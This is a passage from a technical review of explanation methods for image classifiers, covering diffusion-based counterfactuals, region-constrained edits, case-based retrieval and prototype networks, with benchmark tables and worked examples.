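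Each repair experiment involved only two classes and therefore one boundary. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs of classes, and a shortcut may affect only a few of them. Delzer and Bender warn that generating counterfactuals for every change of class could quickly become infeasible, so an inspector has to choose which pairs to examine, perhaps starting with those the model confuses most often or those where a mistake would do the most harm.

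## When does a counterfactual image mislead?

A counterfactual image can look realistic and change the prediction, yet still mislead people about how the classifier works. The change may work only because of a quirk in one network. The image generator may add features of its own or hide the ones that the classifier uses. When changes appear all over the image, people may be unable to tell which ones mattered. A single counterfactual can also leave out other changes that would have worked equally well.

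### Flips that hold for only one network

As an image changes gradually, a network's score usually follows a broad trend with small local dips. A search for the smallest change can stop in one of these dips, where the prediction flips for reasons that have little to do with how the network classifies most images. Image generators filter out many such changes, but dips also occur among realistic images. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that most earlier methods have no way to avoid them.

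Three requirements for counterfactual explanations have been adapted from a 1993 work on explaining expert systems. Fidelity means that the change is realistic and the model responds strongly to it. Understandability means that only a few meaningful features change. For example, if a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", it is better to change the mouth clearly than to combine faint changes to unrelated pixels, even if the faint changes are smaller in total. Sufficiency means that the user gets enough different counterfactuals to act on, since a model may have several faults.

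To measure fidelity, Bender and colleagues train a second network, with different random starting weights, to reproduce the first one's outputs. They then check whether each counterfactual flips this copy too:

non-adversarial rate = counterfactuals that flip both networks / counterfactuals that flip the original

A change to a feature that both networks use should flip both predictions, but a change that exploits a quirk in one network's weights is unlikely to flip the other's. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of predictions flipped, followed by the non-adversarial rate. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME, and SCE is the smooth counterfactual explorer, the group's own method. The classifier is a ResNet-18 unless the table names another.

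| Task | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 78.0 | 99.0 / 98.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
| Blond hair | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 51.0 / 80.4 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smiling, with watermark | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 34.0 / 55.9 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Smiling, with watermark (vision transformer) | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 59.0 / 54.6 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
| Squares | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 3.4 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
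| Camelyon17 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

On the watermarked faces, DiME flipped 88.5% of predictions and SCE flipped 94.0%, but only 12.4% of DiME's flips held on the copy. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that flipped both networks' predictions, which was about 11% for DiME and 94% for SCE. SCE did less well on ordinary smiles, where its share was 75%, compared with 97% for ACE and 91% for DiME. On the Camelyon17 tissue samples, SCE flipped only 53% of predictions, and its lead over FastDiME on the combined measure was small, at 53% to 47%.

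A high non-adversarial rate doesn't mean that the classifier relies on the proper feature. If both networks use the watermark, a counterfactual that only makes the watermark bolder will pass. A quirk of the original that the copy lacks is still a real weakness that an attacker could exploit. The test also somewhat favours SCE, because SCE gets its directions from one trained copy of the classifier and the test uses another.

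A different measure avoids this last problem, but requires datasets where researchers know which feature the classifier mainly uses. Bender and colleagues compare how often the counterfactuals change that feature with how often it dominates the classifier's decisions. On Squares, where the dominant feature is the background, the ratio was 104% for SCE, 37% for ACE and zero for DiME. Someone who saw only DiME's images would have had no sign that the background mattered.

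### How the smooth counterfactual explorer works

SCE combines the diffusion filter and restored pixels of ACE with two new parts, a smoothed copy of the classifier and a rule against repeating changes. It works as follows:

1. Train the smoothed copy to match the classifier's outputs on altered images, including adversarial examples and blends of two pictures. The copy also uses smoother activation functions, so its score has fewer local dips.
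2. Start from the original image. Add noise, remove it with the diffusion model and pass the result to the copy. Then change the image slightly in the direction that lowers the copy's score for the current class.
3. Cancel any part of this change that repeats an earlier counterfactual for the same image.
4. Restore the original pixels outside the areas that need to change, and use the diffusion model to blend the two. ACE does this once at the end, whereas SCE does it at every step.
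5. Give the image to the original classifier. If the prediction has not changed by the required margin, return to step 2 with the altered image.
6. Save the counterfactual and begin again from the original image to look for a different one. In these experiments there were usually only one or two to find.

Finally, the program groups similar changes from the whole dataset and ranks the groups by average size of change, so that users see the main ones first.

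Bender and colleagues tested each part of their method by removing it and running the rest on Squares. In the table, diversity is 100% minus the cosine similarity between the feature changes in two counterfactuals, so it is zero when both change the same features in the same proportions. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that disappears after retraining on the counterfactuals, with a simulated teacher who knows the right labels.

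| Part removed | Predictions flipped | Non-adversarial rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 96.1% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| Diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 74.8% | 32.8% |
| Restored pixels and size penalty | 100.0% | 93.6% | 6.5% | 68.7% |
| Smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| Rule against repeats | 98.0% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 89.9% |

Without the smoothed copy, the method almost never found a counterfactual. The classifier's score is nearly flat over large parts of this dataset, so its own gradient gives little information about how to change the image. Removing the rule against repeats destroyed the diversity but reduced the gain by only 3.5 points, probably because Squares has a single shortcut and one good counterfactual is enough to reveal it.

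These results come from one artificial dataset, and SCE was less effective elsewhere. Its gain was 69.6% for the ResNet-18 on watermarked faces, but 30.9% for the vision transformer and 22.0% on Camelyon17. It still had the highest gain in every test that measured gain. In a later paper, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe gradient searches of this kind, including SCE, as slow and often prone to adversarial noise.

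### Why a realistic image may not be faithful

A small experiment with handwritten digits shows why realism is a poor guide to faithfulness. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network on MNIST and used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method produced a digit almost indistinguishable from the original. Schut and colleagues' uncertainty-based method produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a VAE, produced a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so these probabilities don't show which image best explains the network.

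The REVISE image looks the best, but the VAE learned the shape of a 7 independently of the classifier. Suppose the classifier used only the left side of the loop in the 9. The VAE might be unable to erase that side without redrawing the whole digit, and a reader would then wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the complete shape of a 7.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate two standards. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real images of the target class, and faithful if it resembles what the model has learned about that class. To find out what the model has learned, they start from random values and repeatedly adjust them to raise the model's score for the class, adding a little noise each time. They measure a counterfactual's unfaithfulness by its average distance from the resulting samples.

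Their own method, ECCCo, uses no generator. It searches for an image with a high raw score for the target class and penalises images for which several classes remain credible. The result looks realistic only if the classifier itself has learned realistic features. With a plain classifier of photographs, it could well look like noise. That would be a fair warning about the classifier, but the user would learn little from it about which features matter.

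Unlike ECCCo, *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) doesn't use the classifier at all. It learns from two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, which features the sets share and which appear in only one of them. It then swaps only the features that aren't shared. He and Gori present independence from the classifier as an advantage because the classifier's biases have less effect on the images. That may be an advantage for someone studying the disease, but the images would be the same for a good classifier and for one that used a shortcut, so they can't show whether a particular classifier uses one.

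### Explanations guided by a second model

Cone projection raises a similar problem, because the visible changes come largely from the robust classifier. If the plain classifier also assigns the finished image to the target class, that reveals little about the features it uses, since almost any accurate classifier would label an ape with orange fur and an orangutan's face as an orangutan. The plain classifier may even rely on the faint patterns that the robust one was trained not to use.

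One way to check is to replace the plain classifier and keep the robust one. If the images hardly change, they mainly reflect the robust classifier. The earlier test with a random classifier suggests this can happen.

SCE also relies on a second model, but that model learns to imitate the classifier under inspection instead of learning the classes from labelled data. The visible changes in SCE's counterfactuals therefore reflect the original classifier more closely. They still reflect it imperfectly, because smoothing is meant to remove some of the classifier's behaviour and could remove a sharp response to a small but real feature along with the quirks.

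### Changes scattered over the image

Even a faithful counterfactual can be hard to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2025) shows one that changes a classifier's prediction from "jay" to "bulbul". It differs from the original image in the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these differences could have changed the prediction, and people are likely to pick the one they expected.

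Their remedy is to fix a region in advance and forbid changes anywhere else:

the classifier assigns x′ to the target class, and x′ = x at every pixel outside the region

If only the head can change, the cause of the flip must be somewhere in the head. A second image, in which only the body can change, tests the feathers separately.

The method, RCSB, uses a generator trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. It starts from the photograph with the region partly obscured, so the classifier's input always includes the real surroundings. At each step, RCSB estimates the finished picture, computes the classifier's gradient on this estimate and uses it to steer the filling towards the target class. It also smooths and rescales the gradients to avoid sudden jumps. Users can draw the region by hand or name an object for another program to outline. Otherwise, RCSB computes a heat map, adds up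 the values within small square cells and selects the highest-scoring cells.

RCSB flipped between 94.7% and 100% of predictions on three pairs of ImageNet classes when it edited automatically selected regions covering 10% to 30% of the image. Its FID for zebras and sorrel horses was as low as 8.0, compared with 33.1 for DVCE, but Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that leaving most pixels unchanged may artificially lower the score.

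In another test, they assigned irregular regions to pictures at random, each covering 10% to 20% of the area. RCSB still flipped 87.6% of predictions for zebras and horses and about 97% for the two pairs of cats, so changing almost any sizeable area can be enough to flip a prediction. A flip shows that the region's new content can change the prediction, but not that the classifier relied on that region in the original photograph.

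Region constraints also work poorly for features that have no location. The colour cast in Camelyon17 covers the whole image, so no small region contains it. Sobieski and colleagues add that their images do not show how the classifier combines several objects. Even within a region, colour, texture and shape may change together.

### Other routes across the boundary

Letting users draw the region to be edited helps them find different edits that change the classifier's label. In one photograph, adding tiger markings to either a cat's paws or its snout changed the label from "cat" to "tiger". A person who saw only the edited paws might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores faces. In another, changing one of several cucumbers into a zucchini changed the label for the whole picture.

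SCE finds alternatives without such guidance. For one smiling face, the first counterfactual covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the second drew a dark outline around the face without changing the smile. For blond hair, one counterfactual changed the hair colour and another changed facial features associated with gender, which exposed a shortcut.

However, SCE can separate features only if they occupy different parts of the image. The 2026 follow-up addresses this with DiDAE, which represents an image as a list of numbers computed by a large pretrained vision model. A dictionary provides directions in which to change these numbers, each meant to correspond to one feature. DiDAE shifts the numbers along one direction, as far as the values in real data allow, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image. DiDAE needs no gradients and is up to 2,000 times as fast as earlier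 methods.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues applied DiDAE to a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. They ranked the directions by how often the edited pictures flipped the real classifier. Graffiti and a direction labelled "tracks" ranked below proper evidence such as the body of the car. The "tracks" direction produced 40 confirmed flips, but the pictures showed that its label was misleading. The feature was a central view down a receding track, and rails elsewhere in the image did not count. Retraining on these counterfactuals raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. DiDAE can still miss a feature the classifier uses if the dictionary has no direction for it, and its images again depend on a generator.

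### Following the path through the boundary

Most methods return only the end point of a change. Mirror-CFE, from Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, instead produces a sequence of images that runs up to the boundary and beyond it. The method works with the classifier's features, the numbers that enter its last layer. This layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space, and Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as a mirror:

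new features = original features − 2k × (distance to the boundary) × (direction away from the boundary)

When k is 0, the features are unchanged. At 0.5 they are on the boundary, and at 1 they are reflected across it. In the two-number model, (1, 1) is 1.4 from the boundary and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Setting k to 0.5 gives (0.16, −0.12), which has a score of 0. Setting it to 1 gives (−0.68, −1.24), which has a score of −7, so the model now assigns its confidence of 0.999 to the other class. With more than two classes, the program has to estimate the reflected point numerically.

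A second network, the decoder, learns to turn each set of features into a picture. Chowdhury and colleagues first penalised the difference between this picture and the original, but the decoder learned to add invisible noise that flipped the prediction. They replaced the penalty with a rule that distances between pictures should keep the same ratios as distances between their features. If a counterfactual's features are twice as far from a real target image's features as from the original's, the counterfactual picture should also be about twice as far from the target image as from the original.

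The sequence can help explain mistakes. When the classifier mistook a 4 for a 9, its confidence in "4" rose sharply near k = 0.8, as the top of the digit bent upwards. When it mistook a checked coat for a shirt, the checks faded along the path, which suggests it associated checks with shirts.

To detect adversarial changes, Chowdhury and colleagues blurred each counterfactual and classified it again, assuming that blur destroys invisible patterns. On MNIST, 99% of Mirror-CFE's first counterfactuals past the boundary were still classified as the target class after blurring, compared with 79% for C3LT, the best of the other methods. But the blur test isn't reliable. The figure was also 99% for clothing and blood cells, yet they judged most of the first counterfactuals they displayed from these sets to be adversarial. Recognisable changes appeared only further along the path.

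Mirror-CFE uses the classifier's own features, which removes one source of outside influence. The decoder is still an outside influence, because its training rewards realistic pictures and any pattern that produces the intended confidence. The method also requires a type of pooling layer that is rare in vision transformers.

### What a wider benchmark found

Published comparisons often cover only a few pairs of classes. In *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested five methods on nine networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and requested a counterfactual for every target class. Alibi-CF follows the approach of Wachter and colleagues. Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE search with a GAN, and Alibi-Proto-CF moves images towards a typical example of the target class. The table compares the share of all requested changes that succeeded with the share of images for which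 at least one succeeded.

| Method | MNIST, all targets | MNIST, at least one | CIFAR-10, all targets | CIFAR-10, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Min-Edit | 61.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| PIECE | 27.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 99.0% |
| Alibi-CF | 60.6% | 76.6% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 67.2% | 100.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |

A study that picked one convenient target class for each image could report near-perfect results for a method that fails on a third of all targets. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Many searches failed because they ran out of time, and others because they got stuck or the published code had faults. A failed search is therefore not evidence that two classes are far apart for the classifier.

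Kareem and colleagues also found that two measures of plausibility were almost uncorrelated. One common measure, IM1, compares how well two autoencoders, one trained on the original class and one on the target class, can reconstruct the counterfactual. The other compares the counterfactual with real images of the target class. The correlation between the two measures was 0.01 on MNIST and −0.07 on CIFAR-10.

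Kareem and colleagues propose adding Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values. It is 1 for large smooth patches, about 0 for random noise and −1 for a perfect checkerboard. When Alibi-Proto-CF turned a 7 into a 3, the value fell from 0.72 to 0.45 because a checkerboard pattern appeared in one corner. Alibi-Proto-CF had the best average IM1 and the worst average Moran's I on both datasets. But Moran's I can't detect changes too small to disturb the image, so an invisible adversarial example would score well.

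The benchmark covers only small images and no diffusion methods. The five methods also required two software libraries, so they did not always explain exactly the same network. In one case, the two versions differed in accuracy by 5.3 points. The benchmark's warning about choosing convenient targets also applies to most of the diffusion papers, because they report results for only a few pairs of classes.

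### Is the smallest change the best explanation?

People don't explain a classifier's mistakes by making the smallest possible change to the image, which is how a counterfactual is usually defined. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an experiment in which 42 computer science students edited 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. They were told, for instance, that the network had labelled a 5 as a 3, and they then changed the image to help the network label it correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. The experiment also used four algorithms to explain the same errors.

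The students made significantly larger changes than three of the algorithms. REVISE, however, made changes about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the measure. Students told to edit as little as possible changed less than the others, but still more than the three algorithms. The students' digits were also clearer examples of the correct class. The network's average confidence in that class was 0.94 for their edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms' images.

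A pilot with five people and 30 simple drawings had similar results. When the network misclassified a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels almost imperceptibly.

This is good evidence that people and algorithms produce different counterfactuals, but it doesn't show which ones explain a classifier better. The students were asked to help the program, and that task encourages clear, typical digits. Nobody tested whether their edits helped other people predict the network's behaviour. The comparison also used the average of all the edits to each digit, which may have looked more typical than any one person's drawing.

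A strong reply in favour of small changes is that a tiny edit that flips the label shows where the network's boundary is, whereas the rotor blades show what people think a helicopter looks like. If the boundary is that close, a well-drawn helicopter would hide this. Altmeyer and colleagues take this side by putting faithfulness first and accepting plausibility only as far as the model supports it. Bender and colleagues likewise value a crude image that reveals a flaw over a polished one that hides it.

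Even so, the smallest change is not always the best explanation. DiME's edits to the watermarked faces did flip one network's answers, but seven out of eight of those flips disappeared when a copy with different starting weights was used instead. The smallest change shows how easily this particular network changes its answer. Finding the features behind its decisions in general requires a larger change that also works on the copy, even if it moves the image well past the boundary.

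## How do case-based explanations choose the cases they show?

A case-based explanation retrieves real examples instead of making new ones, so no image generator can distort what the user sees. Choosing the examples is difficult because a training set may hold tens of thousands, users will look at only a few, and different selection rules can give quite different impressions of the same prediction.

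Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by retrieving similar past ones, has long used past cases as explanations. Its researchers worked out the basic ways to choose these cases for tabular data, before they had deep networks to explain. They often used the example of a program that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. To support the answer "over", the program could show a very similar drinker who was also over the limit, or someone who had drunk less and was still over. It could also show a similar drinker who was under the limit, so that the user could see what would have made the difference.

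### Three cases for one prediction

The two-number model from the first section shows what we can learn from each way of choosing cases. The model gives (1, 1) a score of 7, and its boundary is the line where the score is zero. Suppose the model correctly classifies these three training cases.

| Choice | Case | Score | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar case | (1.1, 1.2) | 8.1 | 0.22 |
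| Same class, nearer the boundary | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | (0, −1) | −4 | 2.24 |

The most similar case shows that an almost identical input has the same class, but the boundary could be almost anywhere. The second case shows that the class extends at least as far as (0.5, 0). The third is the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar known example from a different class. The class must change somewhere between (1, 1) and this neighbour at (0, −1), so the boundary is at most 2.24 away from (1, 1). It is actually 1.4 away. The second case happens to lie halfway along the straight line between these two points, so the last two cases together show that the class changes in the second half of that line.

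The limit of 2.24 depends on the model's prediction for (0, −1). If the training label for that point were "second class" but the model classified it differently, there might be no boundary between the two points. A program that explains a model should therefore check the model's prediction for each case, not just its label.

A nearest unlike neighbour is a counterfactual drawn from real cases, but it may differ from the query (the input to explain) in too many ways. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) give the example of an 80 kg man who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach and was over the limit. A useful unlike neighbour is a man who was under the limit and differed only in drinking over an hour and a half. A woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours with a full meal was also under the limit, but she differs in four features, so nobody can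 tell which of them mattered.

In 20 standard datasets, Keane and Smyth counted the pairs of opposite-class cases that differed in at most two features. These made up less than 1% of opposite-class pairs in nearly all the datasets, and 1.5% in the blood-alcohol data. The percentages may understate how often a query has a good unlike neighbour, because it needs only one among thousands of candidates. Counting differences doesn't work for photographs, since nearly every pixel differs between any two pictures.

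### Letting the model decide what counts as similar

Any search for similar cases needs a rule for which differences matter. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, derive the rule from the model itself. Their system needs the training data and the ability to query the model, but no access to its internals. They applied it to a neural network that predicts blood alcohol from a person's weight, sex, meal, units of alcohol and time spent drinking:

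1. Make artificial cases around the query by changing one feature at a time, adding noise to a number or swapping a category such as "lunch" for another.
2. Ask the network for its prediction on each artificial case.
3. Fit a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to the artificial cases closest to the query. The result approximates the slope of the network's output at that point.
4. Use the size of each coefficient as the weight of that feature.
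5. Search the original training data for the nearest real case under these weights.
6. List the important features, and use the linear model to explain how the differences between the query and the retrieved case affect the result.

The weights can change which case is nearest. Suppose a one-unit change in the first feature moves the prediction by 1, and a one-unit change in the second moves it by 5. One stored case differs from the query only by 2 in the first feature, and another only by 1 in the second. The second case is closer without weights, but the weighted distances are 2 and 5, so the system retrieves the first case.

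For a man of 79 kg who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a blood-alcohol value of 26. The system retrieved the case of a man of 70 kg who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a recorded value of 21. Its explanation was that the longer time and smaller amount both lowered the second man's value. For someone who had drunk nothing, the amount was the only important feature, which is right, because weight and sex do not affect a sober person's blood-alcohol value. A single set of feature weights for the whole dataset would not have shown this.

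The explanation can also hide an error. The 26 is a prediction and the 21 is a record, so part of the gap between them could be the network's mistake, yet the text attributes all of it to differences between the two men. And because the artificial cases change one feature at a time, they can't reveal effects that appear only when two features change together. Nugent and Cunningham judged their examples convincing but left classification to future work. (LIME, a later and much better-known method, also fits a local linear model, but uses it to mark important features.)

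### Cases nearer the boundary

In 2004, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argued that the nearest case is often not the most convincing one. For example, if a man is over the drink-drive limit, it is more persuasive to cite someone who drank less and was still over. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, report that an expert in the 2004 experiment preferred such a case to the nearest neighbour eight times out of nine. In the one exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

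The 2004 system required an expert to define how useful each difference was, separately for every attribute and class. KLEOR needs only an ordinary similarity measure. It finds an unlike neighbour, then looks for a case of the query's own class between that neighbour and the query. The unlike neighbour must be further than the query is from the nearest case of the query's class. This rules out a stray case of the other class that lies on the query's side of the boundary.

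Cummins and Bridge tested three versions on records of 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, whom researchers had breathalysed. Thirty staff and students saw correct predictions, each with two explanations, and chose the more convincing explanation. For each version, the table gives the rule for picking a same-class case, how often the search failed and used the nearest neighbour instead, and how many people preferred that version to the 2004 system.

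| Version | Case it looks for | Fell back | Preferred to the 2004 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Miss | Most similar to the unlike neighbour | 20% | 27 to 2 |
| Global-Sim | The same, but closer to the query than the unlike neighbour is | 41% | 21 to 6 |
| Attr-Sim | Most attributes closer to the query's than the unlike neighbour's are | 24% | 22 to 6 |

The simple rule, Sim-Miss, worked about as well as the more elaborate Attr-Sim, and the two tied at 14 to 14 when compared directly. However, Sim-Miss can go wrong when a class occupies several separate regions, because the case it finds may lie beyond the unlike neighbour. Cummins and Bridge excluded explanations that fell back on the nearest neighbour, so their study only compares ways of finding boundary cases. The evidence that boundary cases convince people more than nearest neighbours do is still nine judgements by one expert.

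A case chosen to support a prediction may convince the user, but it can't reveal that the prediction is wrong. Cummins and Bridge say they aim to persuade the user that the prediction is right, and they tested only correct predictions. If the program wrongly said a driver was over the limit, KLEOR would still search for someone who was over the limit despite drinking less. If it found one, the explanation would be just as persuasive as it would be for a correct prediction.

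Errors in the data make this worse. Mislabelled cases tend to lie near the boundary, where KLEOR selects its cases, so the person who "drank less and was still over" may have been labelled "over" because of a faulty reading. A supporting case can also hide how close a decision was. Cummins and Bridge describe a program in which the three nearest cases vote, weighted by similarity. If two cases with similarities of 0.4 are labelled "over" and one with 0.75 is labelled "under", "over" wins by only 0.80 to 0.75. They suggest retrieving cases for both answers when the vote is this close, which would be more informative and probably less persuasive.

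Boundary cases teach people something when the features have an obvious direction. For example, people know that drinking less makes someone less likely to be over the limit, so they can see that the cited drinker is the more doubtful case. Photographs have no such scale, so a user who sees two sparrows usually can't tell which one the classifier places nearer the boundary, and may mistake a boundary case for an ordinary, rather poor match.

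### Twin systems for images

A program can retrieve similar photographs by comparing the features a network has learned rather than the pixels. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, describe pairing a neural network with a separate nearest-neighbour program that works on the same data. The network makes the prediction, and its "twin" retrieves cases to explain it, using weights that reflect what the network has learned. They count Nugent and Cunningham's system as a forerunner.

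Many retrieval methods compare activations, the values that the network's features take for each picture. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, argue for comparing contributions instead:

contribution of a feature = its activation × its weight for the predicted class

Suppose a picture has activations of 4 and 1 in the last layer, and the predicted class has weights of 0.1 and 2. The contributions are 0.4 and 2, which add up to a class score of 2.4. Here are two training pictures that the program could retrieve.

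| Picture | Activations | Distance by activations | Contributions | Distance by contributions | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 3 | 2 | 0.4 and 6 | 4 | 6.4 |
| B | 1 and 1 | 3 | 0.1 and 2 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Comparing activations selects A because it matches the query on the first feature, even though that feature hardly affects the score for this class. Comparing contributions selects B. The class score is the sum of the contributions (plus a constant in most networks), so pictures with similar contributions must have similar scores for that class. The network's confidence may still differ between them, because softmax also depends on the scores of the other classes.

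In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) compared several ways of weighting features, and their contribution-based method, COLE, performed best. For images, the evidence that the retrieved cases make good explanations was qualitative. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, a network labels a handwritten 6 as a 0. The mistake seems absurd until its case-based twin retrieves training zeros that look very much like sixes. This similarity makes it plausible that those zeros caused the error, and retraining the network without them would show whether they did.

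Such neighbours are less useful to people who don't know the subject. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) notes that non-experts had difficulty with a version of COLE in unfamiliar domains, and proposes choosing cases that are also typical of their class.

### Networks that decide by comparison

A twin explains a prediction that the network has already made. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) limits its definition of a twin to systems in which the case-based part does not make the prediction. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a system in which it does. This system, ProtoPNet, is a network that classifies a picture by comparing its parts with prototypes, which are stored parts of training pictures.

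As in Goyal and colleagues' region swapping, the early layers turn a photograph into a grid of cells, here 7 by 7. A prototype is a list of numbers as long as the list for one cell. ProtoPNet compares every prototype with every cell and keeps the best match:

similarity = highest value over all cells of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the cell and the prototype, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The score for each class is then a weighted sum:

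class score = sum over prototypes of (weight for that class × similarity)

In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With those weights, the two prototypes add 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 to the score for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 to the score for the Brewer's sparrow.

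Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its features and prototypes together. The loss is lower when each picture has a part close to a prototype of its own class and no part close to another class's prototypes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real training picture from the same class, so that users can see it. The third adjusts the final weights. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species and report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks.

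ProtoPNet can be overconfident about a strange picture because it measures distance between learned features, and a strange picture's features can be close to a prototype's. The scoring rule gives a near-zero similarity only to parts whose features are far from every prototype. In *This looks like what?*, a review of 53 papers on part-prototype networks, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) note that such networks often give overconfident estimates on out-of-distribution inputs.

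### When the matching parts do not look alike

Elhadri and colleagues' most serious concern is the prototypes themselves. Users can see which parts the network matched, but a high similarity score doesn't show them whether colour, shape or texture produced the match, and the parts may look quite different to a person. In an example from ProtoTree, a related network, the similarities between parts of a bird and the prototypes ranged from 0.960 to 0.993, although people might see little resemblance.

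The marked area is only approximate, as in region swapping, so the explanation may highlight a wing when the match depends partly on other parts of the image. Some prototypes duplicate one another or represent background. Retraining the same network can produce different prototypes, and image noise can reduce accuracy.

Prototypes can nevertheless expose a shortcut. A network called PIP-Net, trained on photographs of skin lesions, learned a prototype for the coloured patches that appeared only beside benign lesions. Anyone could spot this by looking through its prototypes, without generating counterfactuals. Elhadri and colleagues also describe ProtoPDebug, which lets people reject misleading prototypes and then trains the network not to learn them again. This works only if people can recognise what a prototype represents.

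*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with 22 measures on four datasets. ProtoPool and PIP-Net, unlike ProtoPNet, let classes share prototypes. PIP-Net also learns to match two altered versions of the same image part to the same prototype, and allows no negative weights. The table gives results for the 200 bird species. A prototype counts as active in a picture if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in that picture.

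| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per picture | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0 |

ProtoPNet makes 1,348 comparisons, too many for a user to inspect, but most have no effect on any one class score. About 99.3% of its final weights are zero, which leaves an average of 14 prototypes per class, so an explanation of one class score is short enough to inspect. An explanation of the confidence is much longer, because softmax uses all 200 class scores. Negative weights also complicate the explanation, because they make part of it "this does not look like that".

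In all three networks, a prototype rarely matched the same part of the bird consistently. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype represented from one picture, but a second picture led them to a different guess. They also removed about 108 of ProtoPNet's prototypes to try to eliminate those that represented the background. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which they take as a sign that the removed prototypes still mattered, but the drop is smaller than the variation between runs.

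PIP-Net did best overall, although its prototypes covered more background on two sets of animal photographs. Accuracy on birds was 5 to 10 points lower than in the original papers, partly because Schlinge and colleagues used smaller prototypes and gave PIP-Net a coarser grid than its developers did. The networks might have learned clearer parts under their original settings.

### Is similarity really how the model decides?

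In *Position*, Dodge (2022) argues that developers should use case-based explanations only if the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier "or similar". The main reason is soundness, which requires everything in an explanation to be true of the model. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input using the closest stored cases. An ordinary neural network computes its scores from weights and doesn't use its training images when it makes a prediction. If an explanation implies that it does, users get a false idea of how the model works.

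Dodge adds that the same distance can cross a class boundary in one place and change nothing in another, and a list of neighbours doesn't show where the boundary is. The neighbours may also contradict the prediction. An earlier study of reoffending predictions, which Dodge helped conduct, found that in 16% of test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label. Dodge calls such explanations self-refuting. They fail as justifications, but they may be the most useful explanations for someone checking whether the model's confidence is warranted.

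The complaint about boundaries applies less to unlike neighbours and KLEOR, which choose cases by their relation to the boundary. But KLEOR has its own soundness problem, even with the nearest-neighbour classifiers that Dodge accepts, because it shows a different case from the nearest ones that decide the prediction. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge this but consider the loss of soundness minor.

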